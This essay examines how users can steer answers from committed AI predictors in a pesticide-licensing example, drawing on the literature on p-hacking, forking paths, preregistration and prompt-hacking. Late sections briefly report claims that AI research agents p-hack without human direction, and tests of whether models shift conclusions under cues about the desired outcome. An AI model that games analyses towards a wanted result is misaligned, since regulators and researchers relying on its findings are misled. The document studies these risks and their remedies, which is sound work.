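Alterra's *Revision of the FOCUS groundwater scenarios* reports that, around 2004, PEARL and PELMO were found to give very different results for some of the 125 combinations of crop and location. Applicants therefore had an opportunity to pick a model for its result, though this doesn't show that any did. Denmark leaves less room for choice because the Danish EPA uses three set pairings of model and location, such as PELMO with Hamburg.

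A manufacturer that may switch models between queries can get a lower total risk estimate than any single model would give. Suppose two predictors both put the total risk across the twelve sites at 3%. The first gives 0.45% for each of the six northern sites and 0.05% for each of the six southern ones, and the second gives the reverse. If the manufacturer asks the first predictor about the south and the second about the north, every answer is 0.05% and the total is 0.6%. A regulator that adds up these answers could grant the licence, even though either model alone would have led it to refuse. The regulator should at least require the manufacturer to use one model for every query in an application.

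### The lowest of twenty answers

Suppose the regulator does insist on this but lets the manufacturer choose the model from a public list of twenty. The calculation is easiest in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where halving a small probability is about as large a change as doubling it. The log-odds of 3% are −3.476. Suppose each model's answer differs from this by a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.4. About two-thirds of the models then give answers between 2.0% and 4.4%.

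If the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are above x standard deviations is (1 − Φ(x))^20, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The average position of the lowest error follows from this:

E[lowest] = ∫ x · 20 φ(x) (1 − Φ(x))^19 dx ≈ −1.867

Here φ is the density of the normal distribution. The expected value of the lowest answer is therefore −4.223, which is 1.867 × 0.4 = 0.747 below the honest log-odds. That corresponds to a probability of 1.4%, so the manufacturer gets its licence.

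The models' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since builders use similar data and methods. We can allow for this by splitting each error into a part that all the models share and a part specific to each model. If the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the shared part accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance, and the model-specific part has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √(1 − ρ). The shared part averages zero and moves all twenty answers together, so the manufacturer can't exploit it by choosing a model. With ρ = 0.75, the model-specific part has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the expected shift halves to 0.373. The lowest answer is then about 2.1%, which fails.

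| Models on the list | Typical lowest answer, independent errors | Chance that one is below 2% | Typical lowest answer, correlation 0.75 | Chance that one is below 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 15% | 3.0% | 15% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 55% | 2.4% | 31% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 96% | 2.1% | 45% |
| 100 | 1.1% | almost 100% | 1.8% | 59% |

When the models' errors are correlated, the lowest of twenty answers is typically above the 2% limit. The manufacturer still has a 45% chance of finding an answer that passes, three times its chance with a single model, because the shared error sometimes lowers all the answers enough. When the errors are independent, letting the manufacturer choose from twenty models has about the same effect as raising the limit from 2% to 4.1%, because the lowest of twenty answers for a pesticide with an honest risk of 4.1% is typically 2%.

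These figures depend on invented inputs, because nobody has measured the spread of committed predictors on a question like this. The 0.4 could be too high or too low. The calculation also assumes that every pair of models is equally correlated and that the errors centre on the honest answer. Extreme errors may be more common than a normal distribution predicts. For example, a builder that overlooked the persistence theory would supply an answer of 1%, even if the other nineteen agreed closely.

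If a regulator knows that the manufacturer submitted the lowest of twenty answers, running the other nineteen models is simpler than correcting the submitted answer. Adding 0.747 to the log-odds turns 1.4% back into 3%, but the right correction depends on the correlation, which the regulator would have to estimate.

### Persuasion with models

A regulator might also ask why the manufacturer used this model instead of another. The manufacturer could reply that its model explains the evidence best, which sounds like good scientific practice. Economists have studied how much this argument can mislead people.

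In this literature, a model assigns a probability to each possible observation under each theory of the world. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) considers a persuader who cannot change the data but sees them before proposing a model. The receiver then adopts either the proposed model or the one it already has, whichever makes the data more probable given the receiver's prior.

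Their main example is an investor who wants to know whether an entrepreneur's next start-up will succeed. The entrepreneur's first two start-ups failed and the last three succeeded. If all five had the same unknown chance of success, and every value of that chance was equally likely beforehand, the next one has a 4/7 (57%) chance of succeeding. The entrepreneur proposes that something changed after the second failure, so that only the last three start-ups count, which raises the chance to 4/5 (80%). The five results have a probability of 1/60 under the first model and 1/12 under the second. The investor adopts the entrepreneur's model because it makes the results more likely, although in the example the first model is true. A manufacturer with two contaminated field trials followed by three clean ones could make the same argument about a change of formulation.

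A persuader cannot make people believe just anything this way, because a model that moves beliefs a long way has to treat the data as surprising. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that if a model changes the probabilities of the theories from μ₀ to μ, the probability it gives to the observed data is at most

min over theories of μ₀(theory) / μ(theory)

The pesticide's manufacturer needs to shift the probabilities only slightly. If it lowers the probability of the persistence theory from 10% to 4%, the predicted risk falls to 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 21% = 1.8%. The probability of breakdown rises only from 90% to 96%, so the manufacturer's model can give the data a probability of up to 0.90/0.96, or about 94%. An environmental group that wanted to raise persistence to 50% could offer a model that gives the data a probability of at most 0.10/0.50, or 20%. Because the honest probability of breakdown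 is already close to 100%, the manufacturer's model can fit the data better than almost any rival.

More evidence doesn't necessarily protect the receiver, since a longer record offers more places to claim that something changed. Hearing the true model doesn't necessarily help either, because it fits random-looking data poorly. If persuaders with opposite aims compete, each has to offer a model that fits extremely well, and such models barely move beliefs. In the pesticide case, competition would leave the regulator's belief near 3%. That is the right answer here, but the belief would stay there even if the new evidence were good.

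Commitment stops the manufacturer from inventing a model after it sees the data, but the manufacturer can still prepare several in advance. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) examines this case, in which a persuader proposes a set of models before the result is known and the receiver then adopts the one that best fits the result. With several models, every possible result can push the receiver's answer the same way, which is impossible with only one model because the possible answers must average to the original answer.

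Suppose a new field trial will come out clean or contaminated, and the manufacturer has gotten two predictors onto the list. Predictor A gives a clean trial a probability of 100% if the compound breaks down and 37.5% if it persists. Predictor B gives a contaminated trial a probability of 37.5% if the compound persists and 100% if it breaks down, supposedly because the test also reacts to harmless breakdown products. Both start with a 10% probability that the compound persists.

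| Trial result | Probability under A | Probability under B | Better fit | Its predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.75% | 6.25% | A | 1.8% |
| Contaminated | 6.25% | 93.75% | B | 1.8% |

The manufacturer gets its licence whatever the trial shows. If the regulator had committed to predictor A alone, a contaminated trial would have raised the answer to 21%.

Aina also works out the limits of this method. For each possible result, there is a highest fit that a model can have while producing the belief the persuader wants. The persuader can succeed in every case only if these fits add up to at least 1. In the manufacturer's example they add up to 1.875, well above this minimum. A trial with more possible results would give the manufacturer more freedom. With ten possible results and a prior of 10% on the less likely of two theories, a persuader could induce any belief after any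 result. Aina finds that if the receiver already has a model of its own, a persuader who fixes the set of models in advance does as well as one who chooses afterwards.

Some evidence suggests that fixing a single model helps. Aina describes an experiment on financial advice in which advisers were less effective at changing investors' beliefs when they could give only one account and could not fit it to the data the investors had seen.

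Both theories assume a rather naive receiver, which ignores the persuader's motives and uses only the best-fitting model. A regulator that started with equal weights on predictors A and B, and updated them by Bayes' rule, would get 3% after either result, because the two readings of the trial cancel out. But averaging is not always safer. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that a receiver whose own model fits perfectly would ignore a worse-fitting model if it used only the best one, but would give it some weight if it averaged.

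The regulator could also check whether each model predicts the right mix of results. In Ispano (2022), persuaders must propose an account before the information arrives. Aina explains that the receiver in that theory rejects any model that distorts how often each result should occur. Predictor B implies that about 94% of such trials will find contamination. If most trials of similar compounds find none, the regulator can reject predictor B before the new trial begins. Later trials would also reveal the error, since the builder cannot revise a committed model to fit them.

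### Taking the choice away from the manufacturer

The simplest remedy is for the regulator to announce, before anyone applies, which model it will use or how it will choose one. For example, it could choose the predictor with the best Brier score on a published set of past questions. The choice should not depend on evidence from the case itself. The regulator could also fix the rule "use whichever predictor best explains the new trial" in advance, but predictors A and B show how that rule can be exploited.

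A more cautious rule is to use the highest answer on the list. The manufacturer then gains nothing from adding a favourable model, but the standard becomes much stricter. With twenty independent models, a pesticide would typically need an honest risk just below 1% to pass.

A public random draw after the final query would work for choosing models as it does for seeds. But the result depends on luck, and a manufacturer that could withdraw and reapply would get a new draw each time. If errors are independent and each draw has a 15% chance of leading to a licence, five applications would give the manufacturer about a 55% chance of getting one. To prevent this, the regulator would have to keep the first draw for as long as the product and the list stay the same.

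Publishing all the answers stops the manufacturer from presenting an extreme one as the consensus. If the regulator sees twenty answers from 1.4% to 6%, it knows that 1.4% is the lowest. Haghighat and colleagues describe a related idea from earlier work, the tethered hacking interval, which is the range of a result across all the models that a scientist could reasonably have chosen. But the regulator still has to decide what to do when the answers fall on both sides of 2%, and if it decides after seeing them, it can steer the outcome itself.

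It could instead rely on the models only when all twenty answers are on the same side of the 2% limit. If the models' errors were independent, this would happen about 4% of the time for the 3% pesticide. Even a pesticide with an honest risk of 1% would get twenty answers below the limit only about 45% of the time.

The effect of abstaining also depends on what happens when no prediction is made. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding a prediction is the conservative option because nothing happens by default, and they say that cases where abstention carries its own risk need separate analysis. A new pesticide stays off the fields if the regulator does nothing. But if a pesticide is already on sale and its licence continues until the regulator decides otherwise, the manufacturer would benefit from disagreement between the models, and could create it by getting one unusual model onto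 the list.

### A mixture with committed weights

The regulator can also take a weighted average of all the models' answers, using weights that add up to 1 and that it publishes before the questions are known. In the example with twelve sites, the average of the two predictors is 0.25% for every site and 3% in total, so there is nothing to gain by matching sites to models.

Mixtures come with a mathematical guarantee about accuracy. It uses the log loss, which is −ln of the probability that a predictor gave to what actually happened. Suppose K models each predict the outcomes of T questions, and let P_k be the product of the probabilities that model k gave to the actual outcomes. Its cumulative log loss is −ln P_k. With starting weights w_k, the mixture gives the whole sequence a probability of

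M = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w_K P_K

None of the terms is negative, so M is at least as large as any one of them, and M ≥ w_k P_k for every k. Taking −ln of both sides gives

−ln M ≤ −ln P_k + ln(1/w_k)

With equal weights, w_k = 1/K, so the mixture's cumulative loss exceeds the best model's by at most ln K, or about 3.0 for twenty models. This bound does not depend on the number of questions.

The guarantee holds only if the weights change as outcomes arrive. After each outcome, the regulator multiplies every model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule again. The mixture's probability for each outcome is then M after that question divided by M before it, and multiplying these ratios together cancels everything except the final M. The regulator can still commit to the whole procedure, because the starting weights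 and the updating rule determine the later weights.

Suppose three committed predictors put the risk of groundwater contamination at 1.2%, 2.8% and 5.0%. A manufacturer that could choose among them would submit the 1.2% estimate and get its licence. With equal weights, the mixture gives (1.2% + 2.8% + 5.0%) / 3 = 3%, and the regulator would refuse the licence.

If a pesticide with these predictions were in use and did contaminate groundwater, the mixture's log loss would be −ln 0.03 = 3.51. The model that predicted 5.0% would have the lowest loss of the three, 3.00. The difference of 0.51 is within the limit of ln 3, or 1.10. The weights would change from a third each to about 13%, 31% and 56%, and the mixture would then predict 3.8% for a similar pesticide if the three models gave the same answers. If the groundwater stayed clean, each weight would change by less than one percentage point.

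The guarantee is weak for a single licence. If the honest probability is 3%, an answer of 1% adds only about 0.013 to the expected log loss, so an allowance of 1.10 would cover more than eighty such mistakes. In the short run, the mixture's answers may be inaccurate, but it still protects the regulator because the manufacturer cannot change the weights.

The following table compares the methods for twenty models, again with a standard deviation of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.75. It shows how often the regulator would license a pesticide with an honest risk of 3%, which it should refuse, and one with an honest risk of 1%, which it should license.

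| Method | 3% pesticide licensed | 1% pesticide licensed |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer picks the model | 45% | over 99% |
| One model named in advance or drawn at random | 15% | 96% |
| Highest of the twenty answers | about 1% | 82% |
| Equal-weight mixture | 11% | 97% |

Choosing the model by a fixed rule or a random draw removes the steering but leaves the ordinary error of one model. The mixture does slightly better on both pesticides, but averaging cannot remove most of the error, because all twenty models share it. Using the highest answer prevents nearly all the wrong licences but refuses almost one in five of the safe products.

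Builders could also settle their disagreements before committing. Haghighat and colleagues suggest training one interpretable model to reproduce the reconciled predictions of a group. If the builders committed only that model, premise 4 would be true again.

### Who draws up the list

All these remedies assume that the manufacturer hasn't manipulated the list of models. Suppose the list has one predictor that answers 3%, and the manufacturer gets nineteen near-copies of another that answers 1.2% added to it. An equal-weight mixture then gives 1.3%, and a random draw would nearly always pick a copy. The ln K guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it compares the mixture only with the models on the list. Giving equal weight to each builder instead of each model would raise the answer to 2.1% if all the copies came from one company, but the company could get around this by registering them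 under several names.

Opponents of pesticides can do this more easily. With twenty equal weights, one model that puts every risk of contamination at 40% adds two percentage points to the mixture's estimate, enough to block any licence. However, updating corrects exaggerated risks much faster than understated ones. Each pesticide that didn't contaminate groundwater would cut this model's weight by more than a third relative to a model that predicted 3%. A model that always predicted 1.2% would gain a little weight each time and lose it only when a pesticide did contaminate groundwater.

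This objection is sound, but it also applies to single predictors. A mixture with committed weights is itself a single predictor, and its starting weights are part of its prior, so engineering the weights is a way of engineering the prior. This is harder before the application is known, but it may still be worthwhile for a company that makes many similar products. The regulator should draw up the list itself, and outsiders should be able to read it and challenge the weights.

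In the Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues require every selection that the deployment software makes outside the predictor to follow "explicit, audited criteria", such as the training objective, calibration on the training data, fixed sets of test questions, and the predictor's own estimates of harm. A separate rule for training forbids the builder from choosing a predictor, or a copy saved partway through training, for the effects its answers would have. A builder that kept the copy most favourable to its own pesticide would break this rule.

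The selection requirement does not rule out choosing the criteria after the answers are known. If one predictor has the lowest training loss and another is better calibrated, a manufacturer that has seen both answers could ask for whichever criterion selects the predictor with the lower answer. Both criteria are explicit, so an auditor who checked only how the software applied the chosen one would find nothing wrong. The criterion therefore needs its own dated commitment, made before the first query.

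The safety guarantee also covers only a single predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether it holds when several interact, so a regulator that uses twenty cannot assume it covers them as a group.

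## Forking paths in science and their counterpart in AI queries

A manufacturer that picks a wording, question or model after seeing the answers is like a scientist who picks a statistical analysis after seeing the data. Scientists have studied their version of the problem for longer and have found that it can arise even when nobody means to mislead.

In science, the problem usually involves a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Suppose researchers compare the health of fish near treated and untreated fields and get a p-value of 0.04. If the pesticide did nothing to fish, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in 4% of such studies. Many fields call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Researchers who study effects that don't exist should then get a significant result,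 called a false positive, only 5% of the time.

This works only if the researchers choose their test without regard to the data. Researchers who p-hack try one analysis after another until a result is significant, then report only that one. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, give the example of Brian Wansink's Food and Brand Lab at Cornell, which reported that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators found that the lab had often split up and reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared. Journals retracted eighteen of its papers, and Wansink resigned.

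### When researchers run only one test

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that a p-value can be misleading if the researchers would have run a different test had the data come out differently, even if they ran only one test.

In their example, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on maths problems about health care and Republicans to do better on problems about the military. She can explain the pattern if it appears only among men, because men are more ideological, or only among women, because women are more sensitive to context. Suppose she sees the pattern among men in the data and runs her statistical test on the men. She has run one test and has a sensible reason for it, but she would have tested the women if the pattern had been there instead.

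Suppose there is no real pattern, and the researcher always tests whichever sex shows the larger difference. Her test is significant whenever a test of either sex would have been, so her false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%. With ten independent subgroups to choose from, it would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, even though she still runs only one test per study.

Gelman and Loken write T(y; φ) for a test on data y with analysis choices φ. If the researcher fixes φ in advance, the p-value is valid. A p-hacker computes many tests and reports the best one, T(y; φ_best(y)). The maths researcher computes only T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose details depend on the data. Gelman and Loken think most researchers do this. When critics raise the problem, researchers often reply that they didn't search for a significant result, which may well be true but doesn't answer the criticism.

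A researcher could insist that she would have run the same analysis on any data. Gelman and Loken find this hard to believe unless she registered the analysis beforehand. They point to two psychology papers from 2013 on how the menstrual cycle affects behaviour. One compared days 6 to 14 with all other days, while the other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Both papers reported significant results, and either research team could have switched to the other's definition and truthfully said that it was following the literature.

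One could also reply that a paper should report what the data show, so different data should lead to a different paper. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this view, but they say that a researcher who holds it has to give up p-values, whose meaning depends on what she would have done with other data. It may seem odd that analyses nobody ran can weaken a result, and a Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on them.

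They claim that the evidence for the published findings is weaker than it looks, not that the findings are false. The problem is smaller when effects are large and measurements are precise. Similarly, rewording a question would rarely get a pesticide with a 40% risk licensed.

### How far the choices can move a result

The psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn measured the problem in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011) by simulating experiments with no real effect. Letting a researcher choose between two related outcome measures, or average them, raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Adding ten people to each group when the first twenty gave no significant result raised the rate to 7.7% alone. The option of taking gender into account alone raised it to 11.7%, and the option of dropping one of three experimental conditions alone raised it to 12.6%. A researcher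 who used all four freedoms got a significant result in 60.7% of the experiments.

That simulation shows what a determined researcher could do. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues tested what happens when analysts have no reason to prefer a particular result. They gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds are twice as high for dark-skinned players. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their earlier beliefs about the question explained much of the variation.

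Anyone who could read all 29 analyses and publish just one could have reported anything from slightly lower odds to nearly triple the odds, even though the teams themselves weren't steering the result. The manufacturer in the pesticide example has the same kind of opportunity with the twenty committed predictors. Each builder may have made reasonable choices in good faith, but the manufacturer steers the outcome when it picks from the results.

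### Preregistration and multiverse analysis

The standard remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before they collect data. According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), medicine adopted it before the social sciences did, and the American register ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Psychologists became more interested as evidence grew that many findings could not be replicated. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, reported its attempt to repeat published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the repeats' effects were about half as large.

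Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Vaccaro takes this as early evidence that the reform works. The difference is consistent with that, but it could also arise if researchers are more willing to preregister some kinds of study than others.

Researchers who register a plan can still run other analyses if they label the results as exploratory rather than as tests of the original hypothesis. The regulator's follow-up questions about the pesticide have a similar status.

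Thomas and colleagues point out that preregistration protects against p-hacking because the data don't exist yet. If the data already existed, a researcher could analyse them in private, find what works and then register it. She could do the same with a language model that is already public, so Thomas and colleagues suggest registering experiments for the next model to be released. The pesticide manufacturer could likewise query a public predictor 200 times before registering a query.

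Another remedy is multiverse analysis, in which researchers run all the defensible analyses and report all the results. Vaccaro used it to test whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. She used 2,430 versions of the experiment, which differed in features such as the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong movement in the opposite direction. A researcher who reported only one version could have reported either of these effects or no anchoring.

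For the pesticide, a multiverse analysis would ask every accepted predictor the question in every acceptable wording. This directly measures the range of answers that can be obtained and shows how common the extreme ones are. If nearly all the answers were close to 3%, the regulator could see that 1.5% was unusual.

The results of a multiverse analysis can still be hard to interpret. The blog post *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) describes using Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to reproduce one of the blogger's own studies and extend it with such an analysis. The post asks what anyone should conclude from a "glorified robustness analysis", and suggests that the question matters more as AI makes these analyses easier to run. A regulator would have the same difficulty if a tenth of the answers fell below 2%, since the analysis doesn't determine how many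 answers must be that low to justify a licence.

Someone also has to decide which analyses count as defensible, and a selective set can look like a thorough check. Vaccaro imagines a paper that reports consistent anchoring in three models from different families, although the researcher picked those three results from a much larger set that mostly disagreed. A manufacturer with 200 wordings and twenty predictors has 4,000 combinations. If only 1% of them gave an answer below 2%, the manufacturer could still submit forty favourable answers as repeated confirmation.

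Vaccaro argues that AI experiments are unusually exposed to forking paths because they are both cheap and flexible. Experiments on people leave researchers many choices, but each new version takes time and money. Standard AI benchmarks are cheap to run, but their questions and scoring are fixed. Queries to a predictor are flexible, and they stay cheap even when every answer comes with a cryptographic proof.

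### Matching researchers' choices to ways of steering

The committed predictor corresponds to the dataset, since both stay the same while people decide how to use them. The reported probability corresponds to the p-value, and the regulator's 2% limit to the 5% significance threshold. A preregistered analysis plan corresponds to a registered query, which would specify the exact wording, the conditions and the predictor that will answer.

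Each of the researcher's choices also has a counterpart:

| Researcher's choice | Similar choice for the pesticide | Way of steering |
|---|---|---|
| How to code a variable, such as who counts as a Democrat | "Contaminate" or "pollute" | Wording |
| Which outcome to test | A single sample or a yearly average | Choice of question |
| Which subgroup to test | Only farmers who follow the label | Choice of question |
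| Which results to report | Ten of the twelve sites | Choice of question |
| Which statistical model to fit | The predictor with the lowest answer | Choice of model |
| When to stop collecting data | Another random seed after a high answer | Setting left out of the commitment |

Some choices fit more than one row. In Gelman and Loken's example, the researcher measures party allegiance on a seven-point scale and has to decide what to do with people in the middle. Counting them as Democrats and leaving them out lead to comparisons of different groups, though they may look like two ways of asking the same question. Choices about coding are therefore often closer to near-paraphrases than to true paraphrases.

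In science, HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known") means inventing a hypothesis to fit the results. A manufacturer that defines contamination only after seeing the answers does much the same.

### When a language model does the measuring

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label large numbers of texts, for example marking speeches as left-wing or right-wing, and then run statistical tests on the labels. The wording of the prompt and the choice of model are then forking paths in the analysis itself, and rewording a prompt can change a p-value.

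Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, compare p-hacking to prompt-hacking, which they define as adjusting prompts to get a desired output. They also coin the term PARKing, "prompt adjustments to reach known outcomes", for changing a prompt until the results fit an existing hypothesis. They want researchers to register their prompts in advance and record every later change, but their main advice is to avoid language models for most data analysis.

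Their paper is an opinion piece and contains no data. One of their reasons is that language models give different outputs on different occasions, so other researchers can't reproduce the results. A committed predictor with fixed settings and a fixed seed would largely solve this problem, but it wouldn't prevent prompt-hacking. As Thomas and colleagues note, rerunning the reported prompt on the reported model may give the same result even if the researcher chose that prompt because it gave that result.

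Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 language models do 37 labelling tasks from published social science, with five to seven prompts each, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on human labels and others on the models' labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

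They use one measure for deliberate errors and another for accidental ones. Hacking is feasible for a hypothesis if at least one reasonable combination of model and prompt gives a particular wrong conclusion. The hacking risk is the probability of a wrong conclusion when the researcher picks a combination at random. In the pesticide case, hacking would be feasible if any acceptable query got an answer below 2%, and the risk would be the share of acceptable queries that did.

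Hacking was almost always possible. Where human labels showed no effect, some combination of model and prompt produced a significant one for 94.4% of the hypotheses. Where human labels did show an effect, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and some combination reversed its direction in 68.3%. The researcher could choose the model as well as the prompt, so these figures don't measure the effect of rewording alone. They also depend on the number of attempts. Eighteen models and five prompts give 90 combinations, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of getting at least one would be 99%.

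The risk of an accidental error was lower but still considerable. Baumann and colleagues averaged two error rates, one for finding effects that human labels didn't show and one for missing or reversing effects that they did. The average was 31% for the most capable models and 50% for the smallest. For comparison, random conclusions that report no effect half the time would score 62.5%. The risk also varied by task, from about 5% for recognising humour to over 65% for some ways of classifying ideology.

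The error rate was highest, at nearly 70%, when the p-value was close to 0.05. Some of these errors are trivial, because a p-value that moves from 0.049 to 0.051 counts as a changed conclusion even though the evidence is almost the same. Similarly, under the regulator's rule, 1.9% leads to a licence and 2.1% to a refusal.

People can hack easily even though the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors, because a prompt can change the conclusion about one hypothesis without being worse than other prompts on average. Trying different prompts could therefore make it much easier for a researcher to get a particular result from a particular dataset, even if it would do little to improve accuracy in general. The committed predictors with equal Brier scores likewise got different pesticides wrong.

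Human labels gave the best protection against false positives. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. However, researchers miss more real effects with so few labels. A regulator can't check a forecast this way, because nobody can label the outcome until the ten years are over.

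The most capable models in this study were from the generation of GPT-4o and Qwen 3, so the error rates may be lower now. Thomas and colleagues tested 20 newer models, released between August 2025 and May 2026, with up to eleven combinations of prompt and settings. In one task, the models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. Presumably none were, because the reviews are older than the widely available language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when it received them one at a time, but 11 to 13 when it received them in batches of ten. Claude Opus 4.7, released two months later, labelled none as AI-written under any of the eleven combinations.

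The other task left more room for choice. The models compared what 100 people ate on two consecutive days and judged on which day each person consumed fewer calories. In fact, 49% of them consumed fewer on the second day. Claude Opus 4.7's answers put that share between 49% and 56%, depending on the combination. A researcher could use the highest figure to suggest that a diet programme begun between the two days had worked, although there was no programme.

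### When an agent chooses the analysis

AI systems can also choose the analysis themselves. *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis* (2024), an early blog post on the subject, raised the concern that people would paste in their data and a question and accept whatever analysis was most popular. Coding agents can now write and run the code for an entire study, so they could search for a significant result without a person trying each version of the analysis.

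Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) examined whether they do by running 640 sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex analysed data from four published papers that had found no effect. When the researchers explicitly asked for significant results, both agents refused and called the request misconduct.

This is encouraging, but it covers only an explicit request to cheat. A user who asks an agent to find "the specification that shows the effect most clearly" may want the same thing without realising it is wrong. Thomas and colleagues cite this study, along with another, as evidence that AI research systems p-hack frequently and without human direction. The refusals neither support that claim nor rule it out.

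*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes research on statistical methods, which examines whether analysts can find the truth, from research on p-hacking, which examines whether pressure leads them away from it. The paper tests language models' resistance to pressure by adding irrelevant cues about the desired outcome and checking whether the conclusions change. An agent that writes queries for a regulator would need to pass this kind of test as well as refuse open requests for a particular answer, because a request for a safety assessment can easily reveal which answer the user hopes for.

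### Steering by a well-meaning user

Accidental errors like those Baumann and colleagues counted are not steering if the researcher settles on a prompt before seeing any results. But most people try a prompt, look at the output and change the prompt if something seems wrong.

Suppose a scientist at the regulator expects the pesticide's risk to be about 1%, because most related compounds break down. The predictor returns 3%. She rereads her query, notices that it omits the label's maximum dose, adds the dose and gets 1.8%. This seems more plausible to her, so she stops. The dose may well belong in the query, and she has no stake in the licence, but she would not have reread the query if the first answer had been 1.2%.

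Suppose that 15% of the reasonable ways to put the question give an answer below 2%, and that the answers are independent. If she always accepts the first answer, she has a 15% chance of wrongly clearing the pesticide. If she revises the query once whenever the first answer is 2% or more, the chance rises to 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. With up to four revisions, it is about 56%. Each revision may improve the query, but the process is biased because she looks for faults only in queries that give high answers. A colleague who expected a high risk and questioned only low answers would introduce the opposite bias.

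The scientist could sincerely say that she would have added the dose even if that had raised the answer, so she would pass the earlier test for steering. The test therefore has to cover her decision to reread the query as well as the change she made. She reread it because of the answer, so this counts as steering even though she only wanted the right number.

None of these studies observed people revising their prompts, so nobody knows how often this happens or how much it changes the results. They do show that the choices available to a careful user can often change a conclusion, especially when the result is close to a threshold.

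In her preregistration template, Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried and which models they tested during development. She doesn't regard trying fifteen prompts as misconduct, since prompt development is often a normal part of designing an experiment. But readers need to know about it, because the researcher may have kept the final prompt for the pattern it produced. The regulator likewise needs to know how the scientist arrived at 1.8%. The committed predictor did return that number, the proof is valid, and anyone who repeats the query will get the same result, but only a record of the scientist's first query would show that the predictor had also returned 3%.

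## Where the comparison with forking paths breaks down

Preregistration works only if the researchers cannot yet know what their study will find. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, quotes a definition that requires researchers to write the plan "without access to the data that will be analyzed". A manufacturer that registers a query to a committed predictor may not meet this requirement, because the commitment already determines the answer and anyone who can run the predictor can find it out.

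### Registering a query after seeing its answer

A manufacturer can try 200 wordings in private and register the one that gives 1.5%, and the regulator will get exactly that answer. Registration doesn't protect against this, because it shows when the manufacturer published the query, not when it first asked it.

The nearest case in science is what Maziarz calls pre-hacking, in which researchers preregister a design because they expect it to give the result they want. For example, some older antihistamines cause side effects such as a dry mouth. Patients respond more to a placebo that also causes a dry mouth than to a sugar pill, so a company that tests the drug against a sugar pill will probably report a larger benefit. Similarly, an analyst who suspects that the effect is largest in a few extreme cases can register a method that gives those cases more weight. Both choices are compatible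 with a fully detailed plan. Maziarz mainly worries that competing teams will register different designs in search of novel results, and so produce careful studies that contradict one another.

These researchers still can't be sure of the result, however, because the antihistamine may fail even against a sugar pill. A manufacturer that has already run its query doesn't take that risk, which makes steering easier than it is in science.

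People who build predictive models also work with data that already exist. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) explain that modellers are supposed to score a finished model once on a held-back test set, but that some adjust the model after a disappointing score. Organisers of prediction competitions prevent this by keeping the test outcomes secret. A regulator could similarly deny applicants access to the predictor until they have registered their queries.

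A manufacturer without access could still practise on a similar predictor. Thomas and colleagues used their two labelling tasks to test how well such practice carries over. They looked for combinations of prompt and settings that pushed one model's result at least three percentage points from the truth in the desired direction, then tried the same combinations on the next model released. In the calorie task, 12 of 44 successful combinations (27%) worked again, as did 6 of 23 (26%) in the peer-review task. When the team preregistered the experiment and waited for a new model, only one of seven combinations worked.

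The failure rates are even more encouraging when compared with chance. In the calorie task, a combination picked at random from the usable results had about a 24% chance of success, so practising on the previous model gained almost nothing. In the peer-review task the figure was about 12%, so practice roughly doubled the chance of success. Secrecy would therefore remove much of the manufacturer's advantage if committed predictors differ as much as these chat models do. But predictors trained towards the same posterior on similar data might share more of their errors.

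### A critic can try every path too

A critic with a study's original data can try other analyses, but finding out what another experimental design would have shown requires running another study, with new participants and more money. Reanalysis therefore leaves a large part of the possible variation in results untested. According to Maziarz, a review of 19 social science projects estimated that differences in design change results about as much as differences in analysis do.

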